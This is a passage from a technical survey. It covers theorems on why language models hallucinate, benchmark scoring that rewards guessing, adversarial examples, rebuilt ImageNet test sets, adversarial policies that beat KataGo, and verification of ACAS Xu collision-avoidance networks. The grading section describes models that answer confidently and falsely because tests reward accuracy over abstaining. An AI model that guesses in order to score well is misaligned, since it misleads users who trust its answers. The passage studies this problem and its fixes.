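Memorisation cannot help with a fact that the training data do not contain. This matters most for language models, neural networks that assign probabilities to text and write by choosing one word after another. Developers first train them to predict the next word in a very large collection of text (pretraining), then train them further to make their answers more useful and accurate (post-training). Language models still produce plausible falsehoods, known as hallucinations. Researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for the birthday of the computer scientist Adam Kalai, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

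Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, showed that pretraining leads to such errors even if every statement in the training text is true. Their proof turns a language model into a classifier. Let *V* be the set of valid statements and *E* the set of plausible false ones, with |*V*| and |*E*| members. The classifier accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|. Half of its test statements are valid ones from the training distribution, and half are false ones chosen at random. If *c* is the classifier's error rate, the probability that the model generates a false statement satisfies

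err ≥ 2*c* − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ.

The factor of 2 comes from two kinds of mistake:

- The classifier may accept a false statement. That statement makes up 1/(2|*E*|) of the test, but the model generates it with a probability above 1/|*E*|, which is more than twice as much.
- The classifier may reject valid statements. If these make up 20% of the training text, they add 10 points to *c*. A calibrated model also devotes 20% of its own output to statements it rates this low. Valid statements can account for at most |*V*|/|*E*| of that output, since each has a probability of at most 1/|*E*|, and the rest must be false.

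"Calibrated" here means that δ, the difference between the share of training text above the threshold and the share of the model's output above it, is small. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero because, if the two shares differed, scaling all the probabilities above the threshold up or down would reduce the training loss.

A birthday question has 364 wrong dates and two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know". Suppose a model gives the right date for 80% of the questions and, for the rest, can only spread its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each date then gets 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects the right date for those 20%. The classifier's error rate is 10%, and the bound is 20% minus 2/364, or about 19.5%. The model's error rate is 20% × 364/365, or 19.9%.

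### The singleton rate

To estimate how many facts a model lacks, Kalai and colleagues assume that the right answers are arbitrary, so that the answer to one question gives no clue to any other. A question is a singleton if it appears with an answer exactly once among *N* training examples. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of singletons divided by *N*. With a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/*m* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ,

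where *m* is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has.

In the paper's example, 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, so a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of them. The formula's correction terms lower this minimum. For a perfectly calibrated model, the minimum error rate is 18.0% with 100 million training examples and 7.7% with one million. With 10,000 examples, the formula doesn't guarantee any errors.

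The predicted errors need not be about the people whose birthdays appear once, because a model can memorise those dates. As in the Good–Turing estimate, these singletons indicate how often a question will be about somebody whose birthday is missing from the data. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated method has an error rate of at most about sr + 13/√*N*, so the bound is close to the best possible. These errors belong to the generalisation gap in the identity from the first section, but they are not overfitting, because no other way of fitting the same text would supply the missing dates.

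The theorem assumes idealised conditions: the training text contains no errors, each fact has only one wording, and users' questions come from the same distribution as those in the text. Kalai and colleagues call the last condition unrealistic, but they expect more errors when it doesn't hold.

Calibration matters most, because a model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors but is badly calibrated. "Why Language Models Hallucinate" therefore rejects the claim that hallucination is inevitable. For example, a system that looks up a fixed set of questions in a database and declines to answer any others would never hallucinate. Formal verification adds little for arbitrary facts, because the specification would have to list the right answers, and a developer with that list could build the database.

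Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved an earlier bound that did not account for questions or for declining to answer. *Innovation* (2026) points out that one form of that bound guarantees nothing once the training set is large enough. A further assumption about how probability is spread over the facts removes this problem.

In controlled simulations, Miao and Kearns (2025, *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*) found that hallucination rose roughly linearly with the share of facts seen once. Giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the data, made the model less calibrated and halved hallucination in some cases. This supports the view that calibration affects hallucination, but the experiment used only about 5,000 examples, and commercial models train on far more text.

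### Models too weak for the pattern

Kalai and colleagues attribute other errors to underfitting. Some older language models predicted each word from only the two words before it. Such a model gives "her mind" the same probability after "She lost it and was completely out of …" as after "He lost it and was completely out of …", because both end in "out of". The same is true of "his mind". If the two openings are equally common and these are the only possible endings, the model is wrong at least half the time, however much text it is trained on.

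Newer models have had similar trouble counting letters. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. It receives the word in chunks, such as D, EEP, SEE and K, rather than single letters. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word and found one D. Kalai and colleagues take this as evidence that the first model was a poor fit for the task, assuming the two had similar training data.

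The singleton account explains invented references less well. Authors publicise their work, so most titles appear many times in the training text, yet language models have often made up books and articles. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the peer-reviewed version of their argument, and suggest that a neural network may store titles less reliably than a database does. The lower bound still holds, but a low singleton rate evidently does not guarantee few hallucinations.

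### How rarity affects recent models

Several recent papers report that language models make more factual errors on rarer subjects. *PhantomBench* (2026) describes this as well established and tests models on concepts that do not exist, so any confident description must be false. The models behaved much as they did with rare real concepts. Larger models still do considerably worse on rare facts than on common ones, according to *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026), which cites studies from 2023 and 2024.

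*Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) provides only weak evidence against an effect of rarity. It examined models that assign standard codes to medical terms and found almost no correlation (−0.04) between how common a concept was and how often models hallucinated its code. The evidence is weak because the frequencies came from 100,000 hospital discharge summaries, and a concept that is rare in those summaries may be common in the models' training text.

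Many errors on rare facts may come from failed recall rather than missing knowledge. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) analysed four million answers from 13 language models and separated facts that a model had not stored from facts it had stored but failed to produce. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts in the benchmark but often failed to recall them, especially rare facts and facts asked about in reverse. Letting a model reason before it answered corrected a substantial share of these failures.

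Larger models therefore seem to store more facts, but they still recall them unreliably. This suggests that the singleton rate explains only some of the errors users see. The finding is consistent with the theorem, which concerns facts absent from the training text, because a benchmark of documented facts may contain few of those.

Models may sometimes fail to recall a fact because more common answers compete with it. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) proposes that a frequent association can override evidence in the question that favours a rarer one. In an example from *PretrainRL* (2026), a model asked "What is Yungay the capital of?" ranked the correct answer, Yungay Province, 29th. The paper takes this as a sign that the model had retained the fact. However, the answer's probability was about 6 × 10⁻³³, and the model could have formed the answer from the name in the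 question without having learned the fact.

A model that can search documents does not have to rely on recall. Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which search reduced hallucinations, but give no figures for how the reduction varies with the rarity of the fact. They note that search does not help with errors such as miscounted letters, and that a model may still guess when a search finds nothing.

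### Grading that rewards guessing

Post-training could teach models to admit uncertainty, but Kalai and colleagues argue that common tests discourage it. If a right answer scores 1 and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" score 0, a guess with any chance of being right has the higher expected score. If wrong answers instead lose *L* points, an answer with probability *p* of being right scores *p* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average, which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). With a penalty of 1, the model should answer when it is more than 50% sure, and with a penalty of 9, more than 90%. Of ten popular benchmarks they reviewed, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth might score it below an answer with factual errors.

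The ranking of two OpenAI models depends on whether they are scored by accuracy or by error rate. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined to answer the rest. Although o4-mini was more accurate, it made almost four times as many errors. GPT-5-mini was still unreliable when it did answer, since 57% of its answers were wrong.

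In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested a simple remedy on four larger models. Each model answered every question twice and abstained if it judged that its two answers disagreed. The shares of wrong answers below were calculated from the published scores by subtraction and may be off by a point.

| Model | Right, without check | Wrong, without check | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
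|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed between a third and about two-thirds of the errors, but it lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. The researchers therefore propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in each test question. When they did this, the check improved all four models' scores at every penalty they tried.

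The experiment does not show that developers have rejected such methods because of accuracy scores. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though abstaining lowered its accuracy on SimpleQA. Stating the penalty did not by itself stop the models from guessing. With stated penalties of 3 and 9 and no consistency check, all four models scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering.

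## Failures with more than one source: noise, new test sets and Go

Robust overfitting is hard to assign to one source of failure, because overfitting causes it but it appears as adversarial vulnerability in the identity from the first section. Random noise, rebuilt test sets and the board game Go also test how distinct the sources are.

### Errors in noise and errors under attack

Adding random noise to pictures changes their distribution, so the errors it causes count as failures from distribution shift. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argued that these errors and adversarial examples have the same origin. They reasoned that if a classifier sometimes errs on noisy versions of a picture, we should expect to find a misclassified image very close to the original.

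The argument is simplest for a linear classifier, which has a flat decision boundary. Suppose the boundary lies at straight-line distance *d* from a picture that the classifier labels correctly, where distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the input values. Each input value then receives independent noise drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.

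1. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters, because movement parallel to a flat boundary never crosses it.
2. This part also has a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, however many input values there are.
3. The noisy picture crosses the boundary when this part exceeds *d*. The probability of that is μ = Φ(−*d*/σ), where Φ(*t*) is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below *t*.
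4. Solving for the distance gives *d* = −σ·Φ⁻¹(μ).

If σ is 0.1 and the classifier errs on 1% of noisy pictures, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33 and the boundary is 0.23 from the original picture. The noise vector is much longer, with a typical length of about σ√*n* for *n* input values, which is 5.5 for a CIFAR-10 picture with 3,072 values and 39 for a photograph with 150,528. A typical noisy picture is therefore about 24 times as far from the original as the nearest error for CIFAR-10, and 167 times as far for the photograph. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 picture, a change of 0.23 alters each value by about 0.004, or one brightness level. Random noise as small as an attack therefore does almost no harm, although much larger noise causes errors at the same boundary.

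Moving the boundary farther away is difficult because doubling the distance to 0.47 requires cutting the error rate in the same noise from 1 in 100 to less than 2 in a million.

Neural networks have curved boundaries, so Ford and colleagues checked how well the linear formula describes them. For each test picture, they found the noise level that caused errors 1% of the time and used PGD to search for the nearest error. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, most pictures lay close to the linear prediction. An adversarially trained network departed from it most, and its nearest errors were farther away than predicted.

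The formula is less reliable when a picture has several possible wrong labels. With noise at σ = 0.08, a network labeled a photograph of a panda "miniature poodle" 0.1% of the time. The formula predicts that the nearest such error is at a distance of 0.246, and an attack aimed at that label found one at 0.189. But an attack that could choose any wrong label found "indri", a kind of lemur, at 0.024.

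The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality limits how far errors can be from the typical noisy picture, even when the boundary is curved. If the noise reaches a set of errors of any shape with probability μ below one half, at least half of the noisy pictures lie within −σ·Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error. A flat boundary reaches this limit exactly, so bending the boundary cannot move errors farther from the typical noisy picture unless the error rate also falls. The five networks that Ford and colleagues tested were already close to the limit.

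This guarantee applies only to the noisy pictures. If a CIFAR-10 classifier errs only when the noise is among the longest 1%, then with σ at 0.1, half of the noisy pictures lie within about 0.17 of an error, but the original is 5.7 away from the nearest one. Errors on noisy pictures therefore do not by themselves prove that an adversarial example lies near the original. That conclusion also requires a nearly flat boundary, which Ford and colleagues observed in most of their networks but did not prove. An adversarially trained MNIST network was an exception, since it had become more resistant to small changes but no better at handling noise.

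Small changes can cause errors even when nobody chooses them to do harm. A network trained on noisy photographs correctly classified 57% of ImageNet pictures with severe noise. It got only 10% right after the same noisy pictures were compressed as JPEGs, a change people can hardly see. Its label for one picture changed from "space shuttle" with 99% confidence to "submarine" with 52%.

Overfitting also contributes to errors on noisy pictures. Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on noisy pictures, and it correctly classified 99.9% of the training pictures but only 77.5% of noisy test pictures. Those test errors can be described as overfitting to noisy data or as a failure under distribution shift, depending on whether *P* means the noisy pictures or the clean ones. On the flat-boundary account, the same errors indicate where an adversary would succeed.

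### Evidence against a single cause

Adversarial vulnerability and distribution shift do not seem to be the same weakness, because training against one does not always help with the other. Ford and colleagues found that adversarial training helped with noise and blur but made results worse in fog and at low contrast. Under the most severe change in contrast, their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had an accuracy of 55%, compared with 86% for an ordinary one.

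All these tests alter existing pictures. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, also used new, unaltered photographs to test 204 ImageNet classifiers, including many trained to withstand noise or attacks. One set of these photographs was ImageNetV2, which Recht and colleagues had assembled to resemble the original test set as closely as possible.

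A more accurate classifier usually does better on shifted pictures too, so Taori and colleagues separated the two effects. They fitted a curve β that predicts accuracy on the shifted set from accuracy on the standard set, using only ordinary classifiers. The effective robustness of a classifier *f* is then

ρ(*f*) = accuracy on the shifted set − β(accuracy on the standard set).

For example, if ordinary classifiers that score 90% on the standard set typically score 80% on the shifted one, a classifier that scores 90% and 83% has an effective robustness of 3 percentage points.

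Classifiers that resisted artificial changes had little advantage on ImageNetV2. Across the classifiers with special training or extra data, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of 0.24 with effective robustness to corruptions such as blur and fog, and −0.05 with effective robustness to adversarial attacks. These correlations are low partly because effective robustness on ImageNetV2 varied little, with almost every classifier close to the curve for ordinary ones. Training on far more data helped somewhat, but at best it reduced the loss of accuracy only from 8.6 to 7.5 points.

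Some natural shifts did resemble attacks. Neighbouring video frames look almost the same to a person, yet a classifier may label one correctly and the next wrongly. On two collections of such frames, adversarially trained classifiers had an average effective robustness of 6.7 and 4.9 points. But their ordinary accuracy was low enough that, on average, they still did worse on the hardest frames than comparable classifiers without adversarial training. The results were better on ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of familiar objects, where one adversarially trained classifier was 5.7 points more accurate than its ordinary counterpart.

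Adversarial training can also increase a network's reliance on shortcuts. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) explained this in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* with a linear model that can use both core features, which determine the answer, and spurious features, which are only correlated with it.

Suppose a core feature and a shortcut always have the same value in the training data. A model can put a weight of 1 on the core feature or 0.5 on each. If an adversary can move the input a straight-line distance of up to ε, it can move the first model's output by ε but the second's by only ε√(0.5² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.71ε, because it must divide the change between two features. Adversarial training therefore favours the model that uses the shortcut. This advantage disappears if the adversary can change every feature by up to ε, since the second model's output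 then also moves by (0.5 + 0.5)ε = ε. The advantage returns if the shortcut's values are larger than the core feature's. If they are three times as large, the shortcut needs a weight of only 0.5/3, and the adversary can move the output by only 0.67ε.

Moayeri and colleagues tested 20 adversarially trained ImageNet networks. Ten were trained against attacks that limit the straight-line (ℓ2) distance between the original and altered images, and ten against attacks that limit the change to each pixel value (ℓ∞). In one test, the researchers placed objects on backgrounds from pictures of the same class or from pictures chosen at random. Every network was less accurate with random backgrounds. Accuracy fell more than in ordinary networks for nine of the ten ℓ2 networks, but for only five of the ten ℓ∞ networks. In one of the nine, the relative drop was 18.9%, compared with 9.7% for an ordinary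 network of the same design. This agrees with the linear model, in which a limit on the change to each input value encourages shortcuts only under some conditions.

In another experiment, Moayeri and colleagues gave most CIFAR-10 pictures in five classes a slight red tint and most pictures in the other five a slight green tint. Networks trained on these pictures resisted attacks better when the tint was a more reliable sign of the class, as long as the test pictures had the same tints. A shortcut can protect a network from an adversary and still fail when conditions change. Adversarial vulnerability and reliance on shortcuts are different weaknesses, and reducing one can make the other worse.

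### Rebuilding old test sets

Recht and colleagues created ImageNetV2 to find out whether almost ten years of reusing the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets had caused overfitting that made classifiers look more accurate than they were.

Recht and colleagues built new test sets of 2,000 pictures for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet by repeating the original procedures with new pictures from the same sources. For ImageNet, they took Flickr photographs uploaded in a similar period to the originals and paid online workers to select the ones that showed the right object.

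Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. If *P*′ is the source of the new pictures, the rise in error has three parts:

new test error − old test error = (*R*_P − old test error) + (*R*_P′ − *R*_P) + (new test error − *R*_P′).

The first part is the effect of reusing the old test set, the second is distribution shift, and the third is the sampling error of the new set, which was too small to explain the drops. To separate the first two, Recht and colleagues compared many classifiers from different years.

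The ranking of classifiers hardly changed on the new pictures, and the best classifiers usually lost the least accuracy. If reuse of the old test set had inflated scores, newer classifiers should have lost the most, because they had more opportunity to benefit from it, and some older ones should have overtaken them. On CIFAR-10, the most accurate classifier fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, while a much simpler one fell from 85.6% to 73.1%. Each point of improvement on the old test set corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new one for CIFAR-10 and 1.1 for ImageNet.

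Recht and colleagues offer a possible explanation for this pattern, a simple model in which the new pictures are harder. The model gives each picture a difficulty and each classifier a skill level. If the average difficulty rises and its spread stays the same, Φ⁻¹(accuracy) falls by the same amount for every classifier. A fall of 0.45 turns 98.4% into 95.5% and 85.6% into 73.0%, almost exactly what Recht and colleagues observed. The same fall predicts the new accuracy of all seven CIFAR-10 classifiers in the paper's main results to within half a percentage point. The best classifiers lost no more accuracy than the model predicts, so nothing suggests that they owed their lead to the old test pictures.

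They also showed how much the choice of photographs matters. For each photograph, they recorded the share of workers who selected it as an example of its class. They then built three ImageNet test sets from the same pool of correctly labelled photographs.

| How they chose the pictures | Average share of workers who selected a picture | Average change in accuracy from the original set |
|---|---|---|
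| To match the original set's selection shares | 73% | −11.8 points |
| At random from pictures with a share of at least 70% | 85% | −3.2 points |
| The pictures with the highest shares | 93% | +2.1 points |

Changing only the selection rule moved average accuracy by about 14 points, which supports distribution shift as the explanation. But the original pictures had an average share of 71%, so the first set should have been about equally hard. One possible reason for the remaining difference is that the shares were rough estimates, many based on only about ten workers. A doubtful picture that most of its ten workers happened to accept could enter the new set with a share that was too high.

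The experiment does not rule out every form of overfitting to the test set. If reusing the test set had raised every classifier's score by about the same amount, the ranking would also have stayed the same. Testing for this would require new pictures from exactly the original distribution, such as a set the original researchers had kept hidden.

### A weak opponent that beats a superhuman Go program

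In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a board that usually has 19 × 19 points. A player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. KataGo, a program much stronger than the best human players, uses a neural network to suggest moves and estimate the chance of winning. It then searches possible continuations, and its developers measure the amount of search in visits per move. KataGo learned mainly by playing against itself.

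Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained another program solely to beat KataGo. This adversary could query KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights. It played many games against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. An early version got KataGo to pass too soon, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The researchers blocked this strategy with a fixed rule and trained the adversary again.

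The new adversary learned a strategy called the cyclic attack. It lures KataGo into forming a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture. The table gives the adversary's results against the strongest KataGo network of the time.

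| KataGo's search per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

At 4,096 visits, KataGo is already far stronger than any human. More search helps, but a move with 10 million visits takes over an hour even on high-end consumer hardware. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

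The adversary loses to amateurs and wins only by exploiting a blind spot. People can learn to exploit it too. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of his own games against a highly ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without help from a computer. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other players have since used cyclic attacks against several other strong programs.

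This case combines an adversary with a distribution shift. KataGo's training positions came mostly from games against itself, in which such rings were evidently too rare for it to learn to judge them. Many enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019 without any known case of this attack. The adversary makes only legal moves, but over many turns these lead to positions far from those in training. The adversarial term in the identity does not describe this attack, because there is no original input and no radius ε around it.

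It is also hard to write a specification for a verifier to check. A full specification would have to state which moves keep a winning position winning, and nobody can calculate that for a game with about 10¹⁷² possible positions. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, therefore used practical criteria. A robust program should not make losing blunders that a human would avoid, and training an adversary to beat it should take a lot of computation.

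An adversary can also search directly for errors instead of unfamiliar positions. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) tests both approaches on models that generate board game moves. One attack chooses the legal move most likely to make the model reply with an illegal one. Another, taken from earlier work, chooses the legal move to which the model gave the lowest probability, which leads the game away from the training data. If the second attack caused as many errors as the first, unfamiliarity alone could explain the errors.

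### Attempts to defend Go programs

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with a cyclic attack under way. By May 2023, the original adversary almost never won. But after Wang and colleagues trained it further against the improved networks, it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits with a slightly different cyclic attack.

Tseng and colleagues then trained new adversaries against later KataGo networks and two other defences. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board layer by layer, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

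| Defence | New attack | Search per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on cyclic positions, December 2023 network | Induces the program to give away two stones | 512 visits | 91% |
| Training on cyclic positions, May 2024 network | Larger ring | 65,536 visits | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Final adversary of the series | 65,536 visits | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Separately trained adversary | 512 visits | 81% |
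| Vision transformer | Ring with small groups inside | 65,536 visits | 78% |

None of the defences stopped a newly trained adversary, although some made the attack harder. The separately trained adversary in the fourth row won only 4% of games at 4,096 visits. Training it took less than 5% of the computing power used to train the program it attacked.

After each of the nine rounds, KataGo beat the adversary it had just trained against in most games if it could search at least a little. The next adversary used a ring of a different size or with different stones inside. To people, the new rings are only subtly different and no harder to defend against, but what KataGo learned from one version did not reliably help it against the next. This resembles overfitting, with attacks in place of training examples. Training on more attacks might help, but finding them took 18 times as much computing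 power as training the defence.

The vision transformer learned only from games against itself and had the same weakness, so the weakness does not require a convolutional design. This is evidence against an explanation from KataGo's developer, who had suggested that convolutional networks learn a local method of judging whether a group is safe, which then fails for large groups.

A network's design may still affect how severe the weakness is. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, combined convolutional and transformer layers in one network. On 24 games that Wang and colleagues supplied, the probability of a successful attack fell from 70.4% with a purely convolutional network to 23.9%. However, these games came from an existing adversary, and the KataGo experience shows that resistance to an old attack is weak evidence of resistance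 to a new one.

Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause. A program that plays only against itself always meets an opponent with the same blind spots, so neither side learns to exploit them. They suggest training against more varied opponents but did not test whether this removes the weakness.

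## Aircraft collision avoidance: underfitting and exhaustive verification

Nobody can write down the right move for every Go position, but for one aircraft system a table already lists the right answers. ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. When another aircraft, called the intruder, comes near, the system gives one of five advisories: clear of conflict, a weak left or right turn (1.5 degrees per second), or a strong left or right turn (3 degrees per second). It bases the advisory on seven quantities:

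- ρ, the distance to the intruder in feet
- θ, the direction of the intruder relative to the aircraft's own heading, in radians
- ψ, the intruder's heading relative to the aircraft's own
- *v*_own and *v*_int, the speeds of the two aircraft in feet per second
- the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation
- the previous advisory

The developers calculated a score for each advisory in millions of situations. The resulting table took up hundreds of gigabytes, according to *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018). A reduced version with 120 million situations still took up over 2 gigabytes, while the limit for older certified aircraft computers is about 120 megabytes. Certifying new hardware is slow and expensive, so the researchers trained a 2.4-megabyte neural network to reproduce the table.

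Running that network took 50 times as long as looking up the answer, so Julian and colleagues replaced it with 45 small networks, one for each combination of previous advisory (five options) and time until loss of vertical separation (nine values). Each network takes the other five quantities as inputs and outputs five scores. In the set that later researchers verified, each network has 300 neurons, arranged in six layers of 50. Each neuron adds up its weighted inputs to get a number *z* and outputs ReLU(*z*) = max(0, *z*), where ReLU stands for rectified linear unit.

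### Whether the approximation errors are underfitting

The table is known in full, so researchers can compare a network with it in every situation. The large network's advisory differed from the table's in 2.02% of situations. The network was trained on the whole table, so these are training errors, which count as underfitting under the identity from the first section. The lowest attainable error is zero, because a large enough network could store every answer.

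Calling the errors underfitting is still an interpretation, but two facts support it. Each of the 45 networks has only about 13,300 weights to reproduce roughly 13 million scores, so it cannot memorise them. Julian and colleagues also traced some large errors to a sudden jump in the table. If the system has already advised a turn and the aircraft would still pass within 4,000 feet of each other on straight courses, the table applies a penalty to "clear of conflict". A neural network of this kind computes a continuous function, and a small one needs much of its capacity to approximate such a jump. When the researchers removed the penalty from the training data and added it back afterwards with a formula, the network fitted the rest of the table better too.

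The choice of loss also mattered. With an ordinary squared-error loss, a network gave the table's advisory in 72% to 74% of the situations that required a turn. A loss that penalised mistakes about the best advisory more heavily raised this to 90% to 94%. Some of the error therefore came from the loss, and more capacity alone might not have corrected it.

The small networks make errors most often where a turn is needed. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) compared five of the 45 networks with the tables. The networks agreed with the tables in 92% to 99% of the situations marked "clear of conflict", but in only 57% to 70% of those that required a turn. If 5% of situations required a turn, a network with 98% agreement on the clear ones and 57% on the others would still agree with the tables about 96% of the time.

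These figures may overstate the approximation error. The tables that Boniol and colleagues used cover about 450 million situations, nearly four times as many as the 2018 table, so they may be a different version. If so, some of the disagreements could be in situations that were missing from the networks' training data, or where the developers had changed the answer.

A network can disagree with the table and still be safe, since a weak turn may be enough where the table prefers a strong one. Julian and colleagues tested successive versions of the small networks in 10 million simulated encounters. A near mid-air collision is an encounter in which the aircraft come dangerously close, and a reversal is a change in the direction of the system's advised turn.

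| System | Near mid-air collisions per 10,000 encounters | Encounters with a reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Table | 1.47 | 2.7% |
| First set of 45 networks | 1.85 | 4.8% |
| Penalty removed from the training data | 1.56 | 4.4% |
| Training also took account of later score adjustments | 1.45 | 3.1% |

The "later score adjustments" are changes the system makes to the scores before choosing an advisory, for instance to avoid ending a strong turn too soon. In simulation, the final networks were about as safe as the table, although they still reversed their advisories more often. In some encounters a network did better than the table because its scores vary smoothly between the listed situations, while the table uses the scores of the nearest one.

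Boniol and colleagues avoid approximation by converting each table into a binary decision diagram, a graph of yes-or-no tests that stores repeated patterns only once. One diagram represents about 90 million situations with 483,638 nodes and gives exactly the table's advisory in each. But it stores only the best advisory, not the scores, which the system in the 2018 paper combines when measurements are uncertain or there are several intruders.

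### Safety properties

Comparing a network with the table checks only the listed situations. In flight, distances, angles and speeds also take values between those listed, and no number of simulated encounters can cover them all. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) therefore wrote ten properties that the networks should satisfy across whole ranges of inputs, and built a verifier of the same name to check them. In these networks, the advisory with the lowest score is the best. Here *s*_COC is the score for "clear of conflict", and *s*_WL, *s*_WR, *s*_SL and *s*_SR are the scores for weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right.

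Property 3 says that if the intruder is close, directly ahead and flying towards the aircraft, the network must not advise "clear of conflict":

if 1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, *v*_own ≥ 980 and *v*_int ≥ 960,
then *s*_COC > min(*s*_WL, *s*_WR, *s*_SL, *s*_SR).

Property 8 concerns one network, for aircraft that will not lose vertical separation for 100 seconds and a previous advisory of "weak left". If the intruder is behind and to the right and flying in roughly the same direction, the network must either continue with "weak left" or change to "clear of conflict":

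if 0 ≤ ρ ≤ 60,760, −π ≤ θ ≤ −0.75π, −0.1 ≤ ψ ≤ 0.1, 600 ≤ *v*_own ≤ 1,200 and 600 ≤ *v*_int ≤ 1,200,
then min(*s*_WL, *s*_COC) ≤ min(*s*_WR, *s*_SL, *s*_SR).

### How a verifier searches every case

A verifier must either find an input in the stated range that violates the property or show that there is none. The difficulty comes from the ReLUs, each of which has two cases:

- If *z* ≥ 0, the neuron is active and its output is *z*.
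- If *z* ≤ 0, the neuron is inactive and its output is 0.

Both cases are linear, so the whole network becomes a linear function once the verifier has fixed the case for every neuron. Standard methods can then quickly determine whether any input satisfies all the linear conditions. But each additional neuron can double the number of combinations of cases. With 300 neurons, there are up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is too many to check one at a time.

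Katz and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed counterexample quickly by running the network on it, but finding one is as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Their proof translates logic puzzles into networks. Such a puzzle asks whether some choice of true or false for each letter satisfies a list of conditions, such as "*a* or *b* or not *c*". With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU can test this condition:

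*y* = 1 − ReLU(1 − (*a* + *b* + (1 − *c*))).

If at least one part of the condition is true, the inner sum is at least 1, the ReLU outputs 0 and *y* is 1. If every part is false, *y* is 0. A network that adds up the results for *n* conditions can output *n* only if the puzzle has a solution. Extra ReLUs keep the inputs close to 0 or 1. A verifier that could always quickly determine whether the output can reach *n* could therefore solve every such puzzle quickly. This result concerns the hardest networks, so a particular network may still be easy to verify.

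Interval bounds rule out many of the combinations with little computation. The verifier starts with the range of each input and calculates a range for each neuron's *z*, layer by layer. If *z* must lie between 2 and 5, the neuron is always active, and if it must lie between −5 and −2, the neuron is always inactive. Only neurons whose range includes both signs remain undecided.

The ranges can be too wide, as a network with two neurons shows. Let

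*y* = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*), with −1 ≤ *x* ≤ 1,

and suppose the property to prove is *y* ≤ 1.5. Both *x* and −*x* lie between −1 and 1, so each ReLU outputs something between 0 and 1. Adding the ranges gives *y* ≤ 2, which does not prove the property. In fact *y* is the absolute value of *x* and never exceeds 1. The interval calculation treats the two neurons as if they could both output 1, although that would require *x* to be 1 and −1 at the same time.

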